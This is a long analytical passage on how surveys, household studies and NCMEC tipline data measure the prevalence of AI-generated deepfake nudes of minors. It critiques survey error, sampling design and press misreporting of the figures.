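Joking may also help explain why more boys than girls report being depicted. *Adolescents with same-sex interest*, another Finnish school study, excluded pupils who reported at least six of eight bad conditions in their school building and also claimed to brush their teeth less than once a week. The rule removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in comprehensive schools. If all of these pupils had said yes to a question about deepfake nudes, they would have widened the gap between boys and girls by 1.2 percentage points. The gap in Thorn's 2025 survey was three points, so joking could account for some of it. Adults show a similar gap. In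 a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Australia's RMIT University, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated image-based abuse, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Men may really be victims more often, or the same bias may affect all of these surveys.

### How a few false answers distort a rare event

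Two rates determine how far errors move a survey result. *Sensitivity* is the share of real victims who say yes. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else who correctly say no. Then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Among 1,000 teenagers, a true rate of 3% means 30 victims. If a survey's sensitivity is 80%, 24 of them say yes and 6 are missed. If its specificity is 97%, about 29 of the 970 non-victims also say yes. The survey then counts 53 victims, or 5.3%, and more than half of them are false positives. The estimate is too high because the 29 false positives outnumber the 6 missed victims.

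Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, (0.053 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) gives 0.03, the 3% we started with. No one has measured these error rates for questions about deepfake nudes, so the table below uses assumed rates.

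| Observed rate | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Thorn, 2025) | 3.8% | 1.3% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| 6% (Thorn, 2024) | 6.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| 36.3% (Steel) | 44.7% | 43.2% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

For Thorn's figures, a difference of two percentage points in specificity can change the answer by as much as a factor of three. Steel's figure barely changes, because one to three false positives per hundred teenagers are few compared with the 36 per hundred who said yes. If the true rate were 6% and sensitivity were 80%, about a third of the teenagers who were not victims would have to say yes to produce Steel's 36.3%. That is nearly three times the share of young adults who claimed to have a submarine licence. Bogus respondents on the scale Pew found would therefore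 explain only part of the gap, and confusion over the answer options, or selection, would have to explain the rest.

Thorn's data limit how many false positives there can be. In 2025, 96% of teenagers said no to the victim question, so specificity can't have been much below 96%. Respondents who say yes to everything would also have said yes when Thorn asked whether they had made deepfake nudes of someone else, and only 1% said yes to that in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Such respondents can therefore account for at most about one point of the 6% who reported being victims in 2024 and two points of the 4% in 2025. The second limit doesn't apply to teenagers who were wrong only about the victim question, for example because they believed a false rumour.

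The same test leaves far more room for error in Steel's survey. In it, 35% of teenagers said they had made naked AI images of adults and 33% said they had shared some, while 36% said someone had made an image of them without permission and 33% said someone had shared one. These experiences are very different, but the shares are nearly the same. This pattern would appear if about a third of the sample said yes to most questions regardless of the truth. It would also appear if many teenagers really did make and share images of one another, but 35% making fake nudes of adults is very high when only 1% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey said they had made one of anybody.

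### Victims who don't know or won't say

Surveys can also undercount. Some victims don't know or won't say, and Thorn's surveys may miss young people who suffer severe harm or live in restrictive homes, because Thorn thinks they are less likely to take part. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that members of its focus groups said the survey's numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low. The groups had only ten members, though, and teenagers' impressions of their peers may rest on rumour.

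If only half of victims know about the images and are willing to say so, and no one else says yes, then Thorn's 6% means a true rate of 12%. But even a few false positives can offset this undercount. At a true rate of 3%, a false-positive rate of 1% adds about as many people to the count as the survey would lose by missing a third of victims. The 6% could therefore be too high or too low.

But undercounting can't explain the gap with Steel's survey. If his 36.3% were right, about five in six victims in Thorn's first survey would have had to say no. Shame would have affected Steel's respondents too, because he also surveyed them online, anonymously and through their parents, and a victim who never learned of an image couldn't report it in either survey.

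### The missing age difference

Steel found no significant difference between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds in any activity. The share of teenagers who have ever had an experience normally rises with age, as it clearly does for some kinds of online abuse. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 25% of 13- and 14-year-olds and 35% of 15- to 17-year-olds said that someone they knew only online had asked them for sexual pictures. False positives don't depend on years of exposure, so a question that produces many of them would show little change with age.

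Steel's figures may not rise with age because nudify tools have been easy to get for only a few years, so older teenagers have had little more time to become victims than younger ones. Thorn found no rise with age when it asked about deepfakes, and neither did Common Sense Media when it asked about seeing AI sexual content. Steel also had only 92 to 154 respondents at each age, and he points out that a larger study might detect smaller differences. The flat pattern is weak evidence against his figures, but it is consistent with the doubts about who was answering.

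Steel concludes instead that education must begin before age 13, which follows only if the answers are true. If they are, roughly a third of 13-year-olds were already victims, and many of the images would date from when they were 11 or 12.

Besides the parents who opted out, Steel lists several other limitations. The survey included only English speakers, was done at a single point in time, and had small subgroups, and naked images aren't the same as sexual images. He mentions general problems with internet surveys but doesn't estimate how many yes answers were false. He calls the victim figures a lower bound, which assumes that the yes answers are true. He calls the figures for teenagers' own use an upper bound because he didn't ask about images of children under 13, although leaving out a question would normally make the total too low.

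Steel's data could settle part of this. The consent form told parents that later studies with ethics approval could use the anonymised answers, so another researcher could count how many of the 202 reported victims also said yes to nearly everything else, and recalculate the 36.3% without them.

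## Household surveys and surveys of young adults looking back

Surveys that send interviewers to randomly chosen homes avoid many of the problems of survey panels, such as people signing up for the reward and bots answering the questions. Disrupting Harm, the project behind the UNICEF surveys mentioned earlier, uses this method. UNICEF's research office runs it with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations that oppose the sexual exploitation of children. Safe Online, which funds work to protect children on the internet, pays for the project. Disrupting Harm had no questions about AI in its first phase, mostly in 2020 and 2021, but added them in its second, which covered 12 other countries.

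### How the project chooses children

In each country, interviewers sought about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who had used the internet in the previous three months, and also interviewed one parent of each. They drew the sample in three stages, which usually means picking areas, then homes within each area, then one child in each home. Interviewing clusters of neighbours saves a lot of travel but makes the results less precise.

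UNICEF reports coverage of 91% to 100% for the surveys, meaning the share of the population that had some chance of selection, not the response rate. *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, 2026) reports 95% coverage but a 53% response rate. For the Dominican Republic, Safe Online (2026) reports 97% coverage and a 75% response rate. The uncovered areas in both countries were mostly places too dangerous for interviewers, such as high-crime districts. Children living in institutions or on the street had no chance of selection in any of the surveyed countries. Even Brazil's 53% response rate is far higher than the roughly 6% of approached families who ended up in Steel's sample.

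An interviewer read most of the questions aloud, but children typed their answers to the ones about sexual violence into a tablet, so neither the interviewer nor a parent in the next room would hear them. This should make it easier to disclose abuse, though a child whose parent has just agreed to the interview may still worry about who will see the answers.

### What the AI question picks up

Victims may answer the AI question incorrectly because they don't know that someone made a sexual fake of them in the past year, or don't know that the person used AI to make it. According to UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, the share of children who had ever used AI ranged from 18% to 50% across ten countries, and in the countries with the lowest use a substantial number didn't know what AI was. Some victims there may have said "never" because they didn't understand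 the term.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A young woman in Montenegro told interviewers that, while at school, she had opened a message from a fake profile and found her head on someone else's body. She could not tell whether the sender had used AI or ordinary photo-editing software, and a child in her position could reasonably give either answer in a survey.

UNICEF estimates that about one in five children suffered technology-facilitated abuse in a year. This headline figure leaves out the answers about AI because the first phase had no question about it. Totals also depend heavily on which items are counted. From the first phase, Safe Online reported rates of abuse from 1% in Viet Nam to 20% in the Philippines. UNICEF's newer measure, which draws on the same phase, gives 6% and 43% for those countries, presumably because it adds unwanted sexual images, which 31% of the children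 in the Philippines had received.

The table gives UNICEF's country rates for the AI question. The last two columns are rough calculations that treat each country's sample as a simple random sample of 1,000 children. The ranges use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when a percentage is close to zero.

| Country | Yes to the AI question | UNICEF's estimate of children affected | Approximate number who said yes | 95% range, ignoring clustering |
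|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 | 43 | 3.2–5.7% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 | 41 | 3.0–5.5% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 | 30 | 2.1–4.3% |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 | 22 | 1.5–3.3% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 | 14 | 0.8–2.3% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 | 12 | 0.7–2.1% |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 | 6 | 0.3–1.3% |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 | 6 | 0.3–1.3% |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 | 4 | 0.2–1.0% |
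| Total | | 1,114,012 | 178 | |

### From 178 children to a million

UNICEF converted these rates into numbers of children by multiplying each one by the country's number of internet users aged 12 to 17, which it estimated from United Nations population data for 2024 and estimates of internet use. Its figures for Brazil imply about 16.7 million such children, and 3% of them is about 500,000. About 30 children in the Brazilian sample said yes, so each represents nearly 17,000 children. In Pakistan about 12 children said yes, and each represents more than 23,000. In Montenegro each represents about 50. UNICEF published the estimates without rounding them, which makes them look more precise than they are.

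Brazil accounts for 45% of the total, Pakistan 25% and Mexico 16%. The two countries with the highest rates, North Macedonia and the Dominican Republic, together account for less than 5%. The claim that up to 1 in 25 children are affected in some places comes from these two countries, so it mostly refers to different countries from the "over a million children" figure. Across all nine countries, the total is about 1.9% of internet-using children, or roughly 1 in 50.

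In February 2026 UNICEF announced that "at least 1.2 million children" in 11 countries had told interviewers about sexual deepfakes of themselves in the past year. In September it published the figure of just over 1.1 million, for nine countries. Both totals come from the same round of surveys and the later one leaves out two countries, so the decrease doesn't mean that abuse fell. The February statement doesn't name its 11 countries. UNICEF's brief on AI use covers the September nine plus Jordan, so Jordan is probably one of the missing two. The other would then be Morocco or Tunisia, the only second-phase countries left. The September report describes its nine as the countries with data available at the time, which is odd because UNICEF had already used 11 in February.

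Both totals were also somewhat old when UNICEF announced them. Interviewers worked in the Dominican Republic in May and June 2024, so "the past year" there reaches back to mid-2023. They worked in Brazil from November 2024 to March 2025. The surveys ended about a year and a half before the September report. Because the project has surveyed each country only once, its data can't show whether deepfake abuse is rising.

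### Sampling error and clustering

If 4% of 1,000 children say yes, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the true figure could be from about 2.8% to 5.2%. Unlike the margins that online panels publish, this one has a sound basis, because the researchers selected the children at random. But the formula assumes that they selected each child individually.

Clustering widens the range. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

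design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of interviews in each cluster and ρ measures how alike neighbours' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With ten interviews per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, about 1.4, so the range for a 4% result becomes roughly 2.3% to 5.7%. These values are only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect some clustering with deepfake nudes, because a single boy may target several girls at his school, and they probably live near one another. The national estimate could be pushed up if the sampled areas include one such school, and will be too low if they include none.

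The low rates are the most sensitive to a few answers. A rate of 1% represents ten children, so five more or fewer would change it by half. In Pakistan, 12 yes answers are compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 2.1%, or roughly 160,000 to 490,000 children, before allowing for clustering. The width of that range is larger than the six smallest estimates combined.

Some of the errors cancel out when the nine countries are added up. Treating each survey as a simple random sample gives a range of about 0.85 to 1.4 million for the total, and a design effect of around two would widen it to about 0.75 to 1.5 million. UNICEF's "at least" reflects a judgement that victims who don't know or don't tell outnumber children who say yes by mistake, but sampling error alone allows a total well below the published one.

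Refusals can also affect the estimates. The Brazilian results for abuse are based on 993 of the 1,029 children surveyed. The other 36 presumably declined to answer these questions, and they outnumber the children who said yes to the AI question. If all 36 were victims, the Brazilian rate would be 6.4% instead of 3%. That is very unlikely, but some of them could well have refused because something had happened to them.

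### How far to trust the yes answers

The low rates in Armenia, Serbia and Montenegro suggest that the survey method produces few false positives. About 16 of some 3,000 children in the three countries said yes. Even if all of those answers were false, the false-positive rate would be about 0.5%, and it is unlikely to exceed 1% after allowing for sampling error. That is much lower than in the opt-in polls that Pew tested. An interviewer in the home and a questionnaire about many parts of a child's online life probably discourage joke answers.

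Even so, if 0.5% of children in Pakistan wrongly said yes, those answers would make up about two-fifths of the country's 1.2% estimate and add about 117,000 children to the total.

North Macedonia's result is the hardest to interpret. UNICEF found about the same level of technology-facilitated abuse there as in neighbouring Serbia (9.4% and 9.0%), but the rate for AI images was seven times as high in North Macedonia. The gap was also large on the other image-related questions. In North Macedonia, 4.2% of children said someone had threatened to share sexual images of them and 3.4% said someone had shared such images, compared with 0.8% and 0.2% in Serbia. Perhaps 40 North Macedonian children said yes to several of these questions.

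One offender can easily account for several yeses, by making a fake, threatening the child with it and then posting it. Children who say yes to every question would produce the same pattern, but they can make up at most 3.4% of the North Macedonian sample, because only that share said that someone had shared an image of them. At least 0.9 of the 4.3 percentage points must therefore come from children who did not say yes to everything. In Pakistan, only 0.1% said that someone had shared a sexual image of them, so children who said yes to everything can account for at most 0.1 of the 1.2 percentage points there.

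Brazil shows a similar overlap. Counting nine forms of abuse, including AI images, gives a rate of about 19%, compared with 18.5% for the seven forms in UNICEF's headline measure. The two extra forms, AI images and threats to share images, added only about half a percentage point, even though 3% of children said yes to the AI question. So most of the children who reported a deepfake had also reported unwanted sexual messages, requests for nudes or some other abuse. A prevention programme aimed only at deepfakes would mostly deal with children who had other problems online too.

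North Macedonia's rate may be the highest partly because children there are more willing to disclose abuse. In Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in North Macedonia* (2026), 88% of children who had suffered technology-facilitated abuse had told someone, a higher share than in many of the other countries. In Brazil, children had told nobody in 34% of cases. Children who talk to their mothers and friends about abuse may also be more willing to report it in a survey on a tablet. UNICEF makes the same point in general terms, asks readers not to rank the countries, and notes that a high rate may reflect greater awareness rather than greater danger.

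In seven of the nine countries in UNICEF's figures, more children said that someone had made an AI fake of them than said that someone had shared a sexual image of them, real or fake, without permission. This is odd, because children should seldom hear about fakes that nobody shares. Some offenders send the fake only to the victim, as a threat or a taunt, and children may not think of that as sharing. Other children may have heard a rumour of a fake that never existed.

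The Brazilian report describes the survey as not intended "to measure prevalence or to capture all the possible ways" in which offenders use technology against children, but UNICEF's September report gives "weighted prevalence" for every country and scales it up to a population. The most sensible reading is that the surveys estimate how many children will report each listed experience, and that UNICEF doesn't regard the list as complete. On that reading, the AI rates are usable, with wide margins. They are also the only available rates based on a random selection of children, a stated period and a question that names AI.

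These rates don't contradict Thorn's 4% to 6% for American teenagers. Thorn's figure covers any time in the past, while Disrupting Harm covers one year, and American teenagers use AI more than children in most of the nine countries. Steel's 36% would be very hard to reconcile with the household surveys, though, unless the United States is unlike all nine countries.

### Asking young adults about their childhood

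Researchers can also survey adults about what happened to them before they turned 18. Adults don't need a parent's consent to take part and can answer without a parent in the next room, which matters most when the offender is a relative or the victim fears losing her phone. Their answers also cover the whole of childhood, while a survey of 13-year-olds misses abuse that happens later in childhood.

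Surveys of young adults looking back measure abuse years after it happened. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire surveyed Americans aged 18 to 28 at the end of 2021 about online sexual abuse before they turned 18. They used a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, which gave devices to people who had none, so the sample was much stronger than an opt-in one. About 11% reported some form of image-based abuse in childhood. But the oldest respondents had turned 18 in about 2011, and even the youngest had spent almost all of their childhood before nudify tools were easy to get. The 11% is useful as a measure of how common the abuse of intimate images was before generative AI, but it can't measure how common deepfake nudes are.

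People looking back also forget abuse or misremember when it happened. Someone who was 18 and three months when an ex-boyfriend made a fake nude of her may remember it as happening when she was still at school and under 18, and the survey will then count it as abuse of a minor. Surveying people as adults also still misses victims who never learned that an image existed.

The best-known retrospective figure on deepfakes comes from a survey published in 2025 by the charity Save the Children Spain. One in five Spaniards aged 18 to 21 said they had been depicted in AI-made nudes without their consent while they were minors. This is about five times the highest past-year rate among the Disrupting Harm countries.

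The respondents' ages make the result hard to accept at face value. Suppose that nudify tools became easy for teenagers to use at the start of 2023. People aged 18 to 21 in the middle of 2025 would then have spent, on average, about nine months as minors while such tools were available, and the 21-year-olds would have spent none. For one in five to become victims in that time, abusers would have had to target about a quarter of Spanish minors per year. If the tools became easy to use a year earlier, the average exposure roughly doubles and the required rate falls to about 13% a year, still three times North Macedonia's. Some respondents may have been thinking of images made after they turned 18 or made with ordinary editing software. Spain may have had an exceptionally bad few years, but this figure needs a second survey, with a random sample and a question about the age at which the abuse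 happened, before anyone treats it as a national rate.

Surveys that ask adults about their whole lives don't show how common this abuse is among minors. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* reports that 22.6% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries had experienced image-based abuse by the middle of 2023, but it doesn't separate childhood from adulthood. It also cites an earlier survey in which 1.2% of adults, more often men than women, said that someone had made deepfake nude or sexual images of them. That figure is low at least partly because of when the survey was done and how old the respondents were.

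### Official youth surveys

If any regular government survey asks young people directly whether someone has made an AI nude of them, its results have had little influence on the English-language debate. The closest is the Australian question about hurtful fakes, which doesn't mention AI. The eSafety Commissioner's *Keeping kids safe online* (2025) describes the design of the survey that includes it.

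Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, repeats a survey of the harmful content children have seen online. It recruits some children aged 8 to 17 through parents on online panels and others through schools. Recruiting through schools reaches children whose parents wouldn't join a panel, though those parents still have to consent. Repeated waves could also show a trend, which Disrupting Harm's single visits can't. But the survey measures what children have seen, so it can't give the number of victims.

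Adding questions to a running survey can also make its waves harder to compare. When Ofcom added questions about further kinds of harm in its second wave, it had to leave 27 children out of comparisons between the waves. It had to drop another 1,284 participants' answers from comparisons of the survey's more detailed section, because those participants had been asked about the new harms.

Brazil has had its own regular survey of children's internet use for years, but it still relies on Disrupting Harm for figures on abuse. Ricardo Lins Horta, director of digital security at the Ministry of Justice, writes in his preface to the Brazilian report that people often ask his ministry for precise data on online crimes against children. He explains that comprehensive figures don't yet exist because reporting is inconsistent and scattered and many cases never reach the authorities.

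## Surveys that ask about friends, classmates and schools

Some of the most quoted figures on deepfake nudes come from surveys that ask people whether they know of a case, not whether they are victims. These questions are easier to answer honestly, and Thorn asked some of its questions about "people they know" so that respondents wouldn't have to talk about themselves. But many people can know about the same victim, so the number of people who know of a case isn't the number of victims.

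### The Center for Democracy and Technology's polls

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit, polls students, teachers and parents about technology in schools. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported that 15% of high-school students had heard of a deepfake nude of someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reported 12% for the following year. CDT calls its samples nationally representative, but it ran the surveys online and filled quotas, so the doubts about opt-in panels apply to them too.

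The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) includes that year's survey questions. Students said whether they had "heard about" deepfakes "being shared" that showed or imitated "someone associated with your school" without permission. Those who had could then select more than one kind, including sexually explicit or intimate deepfakes. Students could answer yes based only on gossip. The answers can include sexual audio fakes of teachers or students' parents, but not images that their makers never shared.

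The 15% figure for students who had heard of a deepfake nude includes some cases with adult victims. Of the 202 students who had heard of one, 79% said it showed a student and 12% didn't know whom it showed, so about 12% of all students had heard of a deepfake nude of a fellow student. Of the 103 teachers who had heard of one, 58% said it showed a student and 43% a member of staff, so only about 6% of all teachers had heard of a case with a student victim.

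| Group | People surveyed, 2024 and 2025 | Heard of a deepfake nude, 2023–24 | Heard of a deepfake nude, 2024–25 | Heard of a real intimate image shared without consent, 2023–24 | The same, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, grades 9–12 | 1,316 and 1,030 | 15% | 12% | 31% | 26% |
| Teachers, grades 6–12 | 1,006 and 806 | 11% | 8% | 23% | 22% |
| Parents, grades 6–12 | 1,028 and 1,018 | 7% | 10% | 13% | 15% |

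The two years' surveys cover the same grades, use the same definition and each ask about one school year. CDT also charts their results side by side, which implies that it didn't reword the question. The three-point fall among students is about twice the standard error for random samples of this size. That would be borderline evidence of a change even without the extra uncertainty from quotas and weighting.

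These answers are even weaker evidence that abuse fell. Parents' answers rose by as much as teachers' fell, although both groups were describing the same grades. Students also heard less about real intimate images, so the drop may reflect a different mix of respondents or less talk about the subject. Laird and colleagues describe the change among parents as growing awareness, which is what all of these questions measure.

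The 2025 report also links deepfakes to schools' use of AI. Among students who reported many uses of AI in their classes, 21% had heard of a deepfake nude, compared with 6% or 7% of those who reported fewer. Schools that use a lot of AI may have more of these cases. Careless answers could also contribute to the gap, because CDT grouped students by how many uses they ticked on a list. A respondent who ticked most boxes without reading would be counted in the "many" group and would also report a deepfake.

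### Knowing a victim or a maker

Thorn's 2024 survey used a stricter criterion, asking whether respondents "personally" knew anyone, not including themselves, who had had certain experiences while under 18. Among those aged 13 to 17, 10% knew someone who had been depicted in a deepfake nude made by another person, and 7% knew someone who had made one of another minor. The question covered any time in the past, while CDT's covered a single school year, and the person could attend any school or none.

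In Common Sense Media's survey, 13% of teenagers knew someone who had created AI-generated nudes or sexual content. That is nearly twice Thorn's 7%, but Common Sense Media's figure could include content that didn't show a real person.

An earlier figure, from late 2023, is still cited. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2023* (2024) asked 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 whether they knew of friends or classmates who had used AI to generate nudes of other children. About 11% said they did, and another 10% preferred not to say.

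### Why these aren't victim rates

In a hypothetical country where every school has 1,000 pupils, one school in five has an incident in one year. Each incident has ten victims, and half the school hears about it.

If one-fifth of a country's pupils attend a school where there has been a case, and half of those pupils know about it, then 10% of the country's pupils know of a case. With ten victims for every 5,000 pupils, only 0.2% are victims. The first figure is 50 times the second, even though every pupil answered truthfully and every rumour was true.

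The share of pupils who know of a case, 10% here, depends only on how many schools have an incident and how many of their pupils hear about it. If each incident had 30 victims, the victim rate would triple to 0.6%, but the share who know of a case would stay at 10%. (Common Sense Media cites a case of about that size at a New Jersey high school in 2023.) If every pupil at those schools heard the news, 20% would know of a case and the victim rate would still be 0.2%. A rise in the share who know of a case may therefore mean only that schools have begun holding assemblies on the subject.

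### How the figures get blurred

The organisations that publish the figures cause some of the confusion. Laird and colleagues multiplied the 15% by 15.32 million public high-school students and got 2.30 million. Their chart correctly describes these as students who report hearing of a case, but in the text they suggest that "millions of students have experiences with deepfakes and NCII" (non-consensual intimate imagery, real or fake). 2.30 million students who had heard of a case would correspond to 46,000 victims at the invented country's ratio of 50 to 1.

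The most serious error in press coverage was to count people who knew of an act as people who had committed it. Thorn's *1 in 10 Minors Say Peers Have Used AI to Generate Nudes* (2024) stated the 2023 result accurately. Two weeks later, Firstpost's *1 in every 10 minors uses AI to generate nude images* (2024) reported that one child in ten was making such images of classmates. When Thorn asked people aged 13 to 20 directly the following year, 2% admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else.

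The headline of the Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) is accurate, but the article counts the 10% who declined to answer along with those who said yes, and concludes that "as many as 1 in 5" knew of a case. That is the correct upper limit if everyone who declined did, but some of those children may have just disliked the question.

Other reports confuse one category of deepfake with another. In CDT's 2024 poll, 40% of students had heard of a deepfake of any kind, including harmless ones. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* states that 40% knew of an "explicit" one, more than two and a half times the real figure. Langreo (2024), in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?*, describes the 40% correctly, but the headline could lead readers to make the same mistake.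 CDT made a similar error about its own work in its *October U.S. Newsletter* (2025), which states that 21% of teachers reported deepfake nudes at their school. The figure in *Hand in Hand* is 8%. *Hand in Hand* also gives 21% as the share of teachers whose school had shared a policy on such images, which may be the source of the error.

A percentage can also mislead when a summary doesn't make clear which group it describes. Among the 586 teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI sexual content, 24% had seen some that showed themselves or someone they knew, which is about 11% of all the teenagers surveyed. Common Sense Media's *Teens and Explicit Deepfakes in the Age of AI* specifies the group, but the press release reports that nearly half of teenagers have seen such material and then that "almost a quarter" have seen it showing themselves or someone they know. Most readers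 would take both as shares of all teenagers.

KQED's *Nearly Half of Teens Report Seeing AI Sexual Content* (2026) opens with the finding that one in five teenagers has made AI sexual content or knows someone who has. This is a fair rounding of the survey's 18%, but 10 of those 18 percentage points are teenagers who know someone who has made it but haven't made any themselves.

### The network scale-up method

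Answers about other people can produce an estimate of prevalence if the survey asks *how many* people the respondent knows, not just whether they know anyone. Anthropologists developed this approach, the network scale-up method, after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when they wanted to estimate the number of deaths by asking survivors how many of the dead they knew. Public-health researchers have since used it for groups that are hard to survey, such as people who inject drugs. The basic formula is:

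prevalence = victims that all respondents know, added together ÷ people that all respondents know, added together

Suppose 1,000 teenagers each know 150 other teenagers on average and report 300 victims in total. The estimated prevalence is 300 ÷ 150,000, or 0.2%. Several respondents may report the same victim, but this doesn't distort the estimate, because that victim is also counted several times among the 150,000 acquaintances.

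Few people can say how many others they know, so the survey has to work it out from groups of known size:

people a respondent knows = members of the known group that the respondent knows ÷ that group's share of the population

If 2% of teenagers have a twin and a respondent knows three teenagers with a twin, the formula estimates that the respondent knows 150 teenagers. An estimate based on one group is unreliable, so researchers ask about many groups and combine the results.

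The method assumes that respondents remember everyone who should be counted, and that people who know victims are no harder to reach than anyone else. The second assumption is less plausible for deepfake nudes because victims cluster in particular schools. In a large random sample, this clustering mostly widens the margin of error, but in a small or unrepresentative sample it can badly distort the result.

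Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that anyone who knows a victim also knows what happened to her. If only a quarter of victims' acquaintances know, the 0.2% estimate should be 0.8%. Researchers can correct for this by asking victims how many of their acquaintances know, but they have to find victims first, and those who are unaware of the image can't answer. However, classmates sometimes know about an image before the person in it does, so the method can pick up some victims whom a survey about respondents' own experiences would miss.

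Thorn's results suggest how severe the secrecy may be. In a group of 1,000 teenagers matching its 2024 survey, 60 would be victims and 100 would know a victim. Thorn combined the answers "at least one" and "two or more" when it published them, so the number of victims each respondent knows is uncertain. If those 100 teenagers know an average of 1.2 victims each, and most of those victims are teenagers of the same ages, that makes 120 links to 60 victims, or an average of two peers who know about each victim.

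Two peers who know is very few, since a girl whose fake had gone round her year group would have dozens. If Thorn's 6% is right, most victims must be in cases that hardly anyone hears about, such as blackmail by a stranger or an image that only a few people ever saw. Alternatively, the 6% may be too high. With a true rate of 1%, the same 120 links would give each victim 12 peers who know, which is closer to what one would expect from the cases in the news. Both explanations may be partly true, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

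False rumours raise the estimate, and by far more than in a survey of victims. If a boy falsely boasts that he has fake nudes of a classmate, only she could wrongly report it in a victim survey. In a scale-up survey, every acquaintance of hers who believed him could report her as a victim. If 200 did so, his story would add as much to the estimate as 100 real victims who had each told two friends.

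None of the published polls can supply an estimate of this kind, because they asked for a yes or no rather than a count and didn't measure how many people respondents know. A researcher who added both questions would still need some evidence of how widely news of real and invented cases spreads.

### What these questions can measure

Questions about a school are better suited to estimating how many schools have had a case. The link is simple:

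share of students who have heard of a case = share who attend an affected school × share of students there who have heard

In CDT's 2024 poll, about 12% of students had heard of deepfake nudes of a fellow student. If everyone at the affected schools had heard, 12% of students attended one. If half had heard, the share is 24%, and if only a fifth had, it is 60%. This calculation misses cases that nobody at the school heard about, while false rumours would make the result too high. A survey could narrow the range by questioning many students at each school and asking how they knew, since ten students who separately describe the same case are much better evidence than one. CDT surveyed individuals across the country, so it couldn't check one student's account against another's.

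The result would also be a share of students rather than of schools, and the two differ because large schools have more cases. In 2024, 17% of teachers at larger schools had heard of a deepfake nude, compared with 4% at smaller ones. A larger school has more pupils who might make an image and more potential victims, so it would have more incidents even if each pupil's risk were the same everywhere.

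These surveys also find many more people who can describe a case. CDT could ask 202 students who was depicted, whereas Thorn's survey of the same year found 45 teenage victims. Of the 202, 51% had heard of more cases with female victims than male victims, and 14% had heard of more with male victims. Among girls, 70% said most of the cases they had heard of involved females, compared with 37% of boys, so the result depends partly on which students talk to each other.

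The victim surveys show the opposite pattern, with more boys than girls reporting that they had been depicted. Students mostly hear about images that circulate at school, and the victims of those may well usually be girls. Boys would be likely to hide blackmail by strangers from their classmates. False answers by boys in the victim surveys would also produce this difference.

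## Tipline and hotline statistics

Tiplines and hotlines count things that somebody found and submitted, so their totals look firmer than survey results, which depend on what people remember and are willing to say. The best-known total, NCMEC's count of AI-related reports, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC has since cut the 2025 figure to "more than 400,000" because nearly all of the other 1.1 million reports turned out to concern pictures that weren't CSAM.

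### How the CyberTipline works

NCMEC has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Anyone can submit a report, and federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM that they become aware of on their services. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this requirement to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child online in order to commit a sexual offence. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent about 21.2 million of that year's 21.3 million reports. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. The public sent about 170,000, including some 5,700 from victims.

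A single report may contain a user's account details, a location and dozens of files, or almost nothing. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. NCMEC says it has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. About 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and the rest had no known origin, so dividing the total number of reports by the number of American children would not give a valid rate.

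A change in the law can greatly affect the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, before the REPORT Act, and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the Act and considers the 2025 figure more realistic.

### One checkbox, several meanings

Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a file in a report as AI-generated. Under the form's technical documentation, the label means that the file contains content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, interviewed companies and NCMEC staff and found that companies tick the "Generative AI" box for different reasons. One company may tick it because its image generator produced CSAM. Others may tick it because a user typed a request for CSAM and got nothing, because a user uploaded an old abuse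 photograph to a chatbot, or because a scanner found such a photograph in a model's training data.

A company can explain what it means in a free-text field, but the law doesn't require this, and a company that files thousands of automated reports may well leave the field empty. In *Briefly*, a policy summary, NCMEC asks legislators to give platforms incentives to include information about users and victims.

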